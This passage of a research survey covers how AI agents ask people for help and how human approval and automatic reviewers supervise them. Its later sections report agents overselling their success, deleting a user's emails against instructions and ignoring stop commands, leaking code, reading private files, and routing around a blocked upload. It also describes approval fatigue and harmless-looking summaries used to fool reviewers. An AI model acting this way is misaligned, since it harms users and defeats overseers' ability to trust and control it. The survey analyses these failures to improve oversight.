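Trinh and colleagues used the blockers in HiL-Bench to give this kind of credit without an expert. During training, the agent receives:

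- +0.3 for a question about a blocker
- −0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats one already resolved
- a bonus at the end equal to the share of blockers it found

Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks five questions, the first three of which each resolve a blocker, earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. An agent that never asks earns 0. The agent from the earlier example, which needed 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers, earns 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6.

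These numbers favour asking, which makes sense for models that ask too little. With four blockers, a successful question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the bonus, or 0.55, and an unsuccessful one loses 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than a 15% chance of success. If the teacher's time were more valuable, the designer could raise the penalty to 0.55, and a question would then need at least an even chance. The reward also doesn't penalise relevant questions, even though a person still has to answer them.

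Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Within its own field, each copy found more blockers, asked a larger share of relevant questions and passed more tasks, even though the reward gave no credit for completing them. With only 30 test tasks per field, one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points, so the size of the improvement in pass rate is uncertain.

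The skill also carried over between fields, though with smaller gains. The copy trained only on databases got better at asking about software, and vice versa. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, considers this the most important finding and concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than memorising when to ask about databases.

That is plausible, but there is another possible explanation. All the tasks in both fields had three to five blockers, so the model may have learned to assume that something is always missing and to keep looking for it. This habit would help on any HiL-Bench task but annoy people whose instructions were complete. Beam's developers had to correct a similar habit. Adding complete tasks to the training would discourage it, because every question on those tasks would reduce the reward by 0.1 and none could increase it. Testing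 on complete tasks would show whether this had worked.

### Learning how to ask and use the reply

A well-timed question can still fail if the agent cannot use the reply. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) studied this with an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. The agent did not know, for example, that it needed a pickaxe to mine stone, or that the easiest way to find stone was to dig down. Human players know such things, but their advice may leave out steps that seem obvious to them.

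The agent tries to correct its own mistakes and, by a fixed rule, calls an expert after more than three failures in a row. A separate language model learns to conduct the conversation. It writes a question, reads the reply, asks again if something is unclear, and then writes a complete plan for the agent. Wang, He and Lu trained this model by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions that require several searches, and the training included no Minecraft. During the game, the model questions a person the same way it learned to question a search tool.

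Ten people each helped with 15 tasks. These are the results for the hard ones, such as making a stone pickaxe:

| Agent | Success | Expert's time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 10% | None |
| Shows the expert its log and follows the advice directly | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Uses the trained model with 7 billion parameters | 78% | 122 seconds |
| Uses the trained model with 32 billion parameters | 82% | 79 seconds |

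Most of the improvement in the success rate came from having an expert at all. Training the agent to question the expert raised it by up to another 14 percentage points and cut the expert's time by almost three-quarters. Some of that time was probably saved because an expert can answer a specific question faster than they can find the problem in a long log.

The fixed rule has to suit the task. When the agent asked for help after more than one failure, the expert was involved for nearly 30% of the time spent making a stone pickaxe. Waiting for more than three failures reduced this to about 10%. Raising the limit above three sharply reduced success on this task, because the agent got into situations it could not get out of by itself. For the simpler task of making a wooden sword, the limit could be raised to five with no loss of success. An agent that learned its own limit for each kind of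 task, as the 2019 program learned when to open its gate, might save more of the expert's time. Whatever the limit, though, the stone pickaxe still required 50 to 60 seconds of the expert's attention.

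## What happens when the teachers are real people

In most of these tests, the teacher is a script or a language model that has the answer and gives it when asked. Real people get tired, leave things out, change their minds and approve requests they haven't read.

### What people leave out

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated teachers on planning jobs such as routing vans and assigning nurses. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. An *operator* knows several facts that the records lack, such as that one van has to be back early today. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan, and can revise the plan twice if the operator rejects it.

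Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. Of their replies to wrong plans, 43% rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the same role left out the fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. People's replies were also about 30% shorter.

The study's rules may have encouraged this silence, because operators were supposed to answer only questions about a specific object. The agent would learn nothing by asking a general question such as "Any other constraints?" But the language model had the same rules, so the gap between 43% and 7% is more informative than either figure. The participants were also not experts in these jobs. They worked from written notes and could see an automatic check of each plan.

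The agent looked worse at planning from its first questions with a simulated operator than with people, but slightly better at recovering from a mistake. Its first plan was impossible to carry out in 48.5% of sessions with the simulated operator and 32.9% with people. For its final plan, the figures were 6.1% with the simulated operator and 7.6% with people.

### Which facts are worth asking about

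Tang and colleagues also measured whether agents ask about the right things. They give a plan a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a hidden fact is then:

value = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

Suppose the best route costs $100 if a van can return at any time, and $120 if it must be back by 10:00. The $100 route is useless if the deadline exists, so it risks a loss of 1. The $120 route is the safest choice because it works either way and is at worst 20% too expensive, so the fact about the deadline has a value of 0.2. If a second van also has a deadline but the best plan already brings it back in time, that fact has a value of 0. Most of the valuable facts in Ask2Decide come with *twins* of this kind, which sound just as important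 but don't affect the choice of plan.

Tang and colleagues built a second simulated operator from the human sessions so they could test four models on all 43 tasks. It left out the fact that would have corrected a wrong plan in 48% of its replies after one, close to the human rate.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unusable | Final plan unusable | Valuable facts learned | Twins learned |
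|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unusable, so most of the failures came from missing information. The models showed only a weak preference for facts that mattered. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the valuable facts and 39% of the twins. Asking more questions would not have fixed this. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agent could use the solver to work out which answers would change its plan and ask those questions first.

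### What an agent learns from a simulated teacher

Ask2Decide tests agents rather than training them, but its results suggest what an agent might learn from an overly helpful simulator. Submitting a wrong plan prompts the correction 93% of the time with the first simulator and 57% of the time with people. Suppose a good question has an 80% chance of revealing the missing fact. If the reward depends only on the final plan, an agent trained with that simulator has reason to submit a guess and wait for the correction. With people, guessing would work less well than asking, and every wrong plan would take up someone's time.

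Making the simulator less talkative only partly solves the problem. *When and What to Ask* (2026) instructs its simulated user to answer just the immediate question, but that user is still cooperative and has the information the agent needs.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built simulated users from recordings of 89 real coding sessions. They modelled what each user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what led them to make or drop a request. Another model rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real one, and the average was 53 out of 100, the best of the designs they compared. But in 52% of the replays they checked, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user hadn't requested. A rival design, which followed a script of the user's recorded messages, was too passive instead. In 96% of its replays, it just accepted something or told the agent to continue.

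Training with simulated users can still work. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that beat commercial models after this training, and the result held up in tests with people. It also reports that real users are often vague, while simulated ones cooperate. A developer could therefore train an agent with several simulators that have different faults, including some that withhold corrections. The developer could then test the agent with people before release.

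### How supervision changes with experience

Most field data on supervising agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

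The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. Over time, the number of times its own staff needed to intervene fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But these figures could also mean that people check less. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the data cannot show how many mistakes they missed in those turns. The comparison may also be skewed,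 because people comfortable with autonomous agents are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions.

Newer data partly supports both readings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They seem to review plans more carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks switched off.

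*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers agreed to share, with data up to September 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Anthropic had found that the agent stopped more often than people interrupted it, but the two groups of users differ, so both results could be right.

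Users in this collection also pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually with a correction or a report that something had failed. They did so just as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code, so they were still paying attention. But that code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code that people and agents wrote together. People who judge an agent by its results can easily miss a flaw that doesn't stop the program from working.

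### Tired approval

Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests is likely to approve the next one without reading it. This is *approval fatigue*, and Anthropic measured it with 1,053 paid testers who did not know what the study was about. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

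The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. That might explain why they caught so few dangerous commands overall, but not why they caught fewer as the session went on. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts.

Fatigue also makes approval less reliable as a teaching signal. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous and its user approves all the safe ones. If the user catches 90% of the dangerous ones, about 1 in 1,000 approved commands is dangerous. If the user catches only 5%, the rate is about 1 in 105, little better than the 1 in 100 with no review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving. A system that uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future could then treat approvals given out of fatigue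 as signs of trust.

An approval rate close to 100%, especially late in a session, is a sign that the user may have stopped checking requests carefully. A more direct test is to plant requests that the user should refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that anyone who misses one should get a break, different work or retraining.

The other remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code now uses an automatic reviewer by default on most plans. It allows safe actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. The reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test with Apollo Research, a safety company, it missed 7% of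 the attacks, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Inconsistent or mistaken teaching

A teacher who is paying attention can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success that could be confirmed from the records, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

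Knowledge of the task mattered more than knowledge of programming. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce would count as an expert even without ever having used its programming language. But the link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks, because a model rated each user's expertise from the transcript of the same session. It based the rating partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

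Teachers also change their minds. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the other sessions.

Either problem usually shows up as a conflict between a new instruction and an earlier one, or between an instruction and the records. Suppose the purchasing manager allowed ten days on Monday and says six on Tuesday. The manager may have changed the limit, mistyped it or been thinking of another order. An agent that averages the two limits and allows eight days could choose the eight-day supplier, which is too slow if the manager meant six. The agent should instead mention both numbers and ask which one applies to this order.

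The agent has to remember what each instruction was for to notice such a conflict. Each simulated user in *SWE-WhatIf* keeps a list of requests, with the conditions that would make it raise or drop each one. An agent could keep a similar list for its real user, with dates. It could then replace the old limit with "six days" for one order without making that a rule for all of them.

### Dangers the teacher cannot see

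Some approvals fail because the request doesn't give the user enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any command.

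Even a clear description of one action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. Suppose the purchasing agent needs special permission for orders above $5,000 and splits a $9,000 order into two of $4,500. A manager who sees the two requests an hour apart has no reason to object to either.

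If the person approving an action cannot say what it will change, something is probably wrong. The approval prompt should show them what will change. For the split order, it could show the total spent with that supplier this week. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems in which people review a plan before the agent starts, or edit the details of an action instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

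These summaries should come from a source other than the agent, if possible. The Singapore document cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A separate program that lists the affected files or adds up the orders is harder to manipulate. It also helps to send the request to someone who knows the subject, since a person who doesn't know a drug's normal dose won't recognize a dangerous one from a summary.

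### Learning to please the teacher

An agent that learns from user approval, whether through ratings or through the edits users keep, learns to do what gets approved. Usually that means doing good work, but it can also mean making the work look better than it is. Suppose an agent has finished only part of a job. If it admits this, the user approves half of the time. If it reports complete success, the user approves unless they check. The false report therefore gets more approval on average when the user checks fewer than half of the reports.

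This changes if the agent loses 4 points when a check exposes a false report. Overselling then earns (1 − c) − 4c on average, where c is the share of reports the user checks. Honesty earns 0.5, so it becomes the better policy once the user checks more than one report in ten. A user who checks fewer than that, perhaps because they are tired, would still teach the agent to oversell.

Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions. This does not show that training on approval caused the overselling, since an agent that misjudges its own work can mislead the user in the same way.

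One possible sign that an agent is adapting to weak supervision, or encouraging it, is a gap between what it reports and what tests or later use reveal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests also checking whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its user seems to tire.

The remedy is to base the reward on results that the agent cannot achieve by persuasion alone, such as passing hidden tests, and to inspect a random sample of its work closely. The inspector should have no stake in whether the work passes. A project manager who needs it approved by Friday, for example, has the same incentive as the agent to see it pass.

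### When the agent does not wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It had performed well on a test inbox for weeks, but in her real inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that the experience had humbled her.

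The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during *context compaction*. An agent built on a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job reaches that limit, the agent replaces earlier text with a shorter version, which may leave out an instruction. The real inbox was much larger than the test one, so weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox showed little about this risk. Compaction does not explain why the agent also ignored her repeated commands to stop.

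Agents exceed their instructions in short tasks too. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In each task, the agent could do the job properly but could also do something its user had not authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to fix a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there under the user's name. The study tested four models, each with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of supporting software. The agent exceeded its authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol setup to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 setup.

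These tasks contain situations known to lead agents into violations, so the rate in everyday use may be lower. But Zhang and colleagues counted only the violations they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Completing a task did not mean the agent had behaved well, since 19.1% of successful runs included a violation. The violation rate was almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents committed violations more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

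The most reliable remedy for a lost instruction is to enforce it outside the agent. If OpenClaw had been given read-only access to Yue's email until she approved its list, it could not have deleted anything before then, even if it lost all her instructions. Designers can also store standing instructions where compaction cannot remove them, and provide a stop button that cuts off the agent's access instead of sending it another message.

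Permissions are less precise than instructions, though. In another of the runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash was supposed to find a sales target in its workspace, but it searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file, which it was technically able to do. Blocking one route can also lead an agent to try another. At Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic reviewer stopped it.

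When permissions cannot separate authorized actions from unauthorized ones, the agent has to ask the user. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the supporting software, the reasoning effort and the field of work. It may still overstate the benefit of asking, since an agent careful enough to ask may also be more careful in other ways. The simulated user also answered whenever the agent asked and refused every proposal that went beyond the instruction, whereas a real user might be asleep or approve a proposal without reading it.
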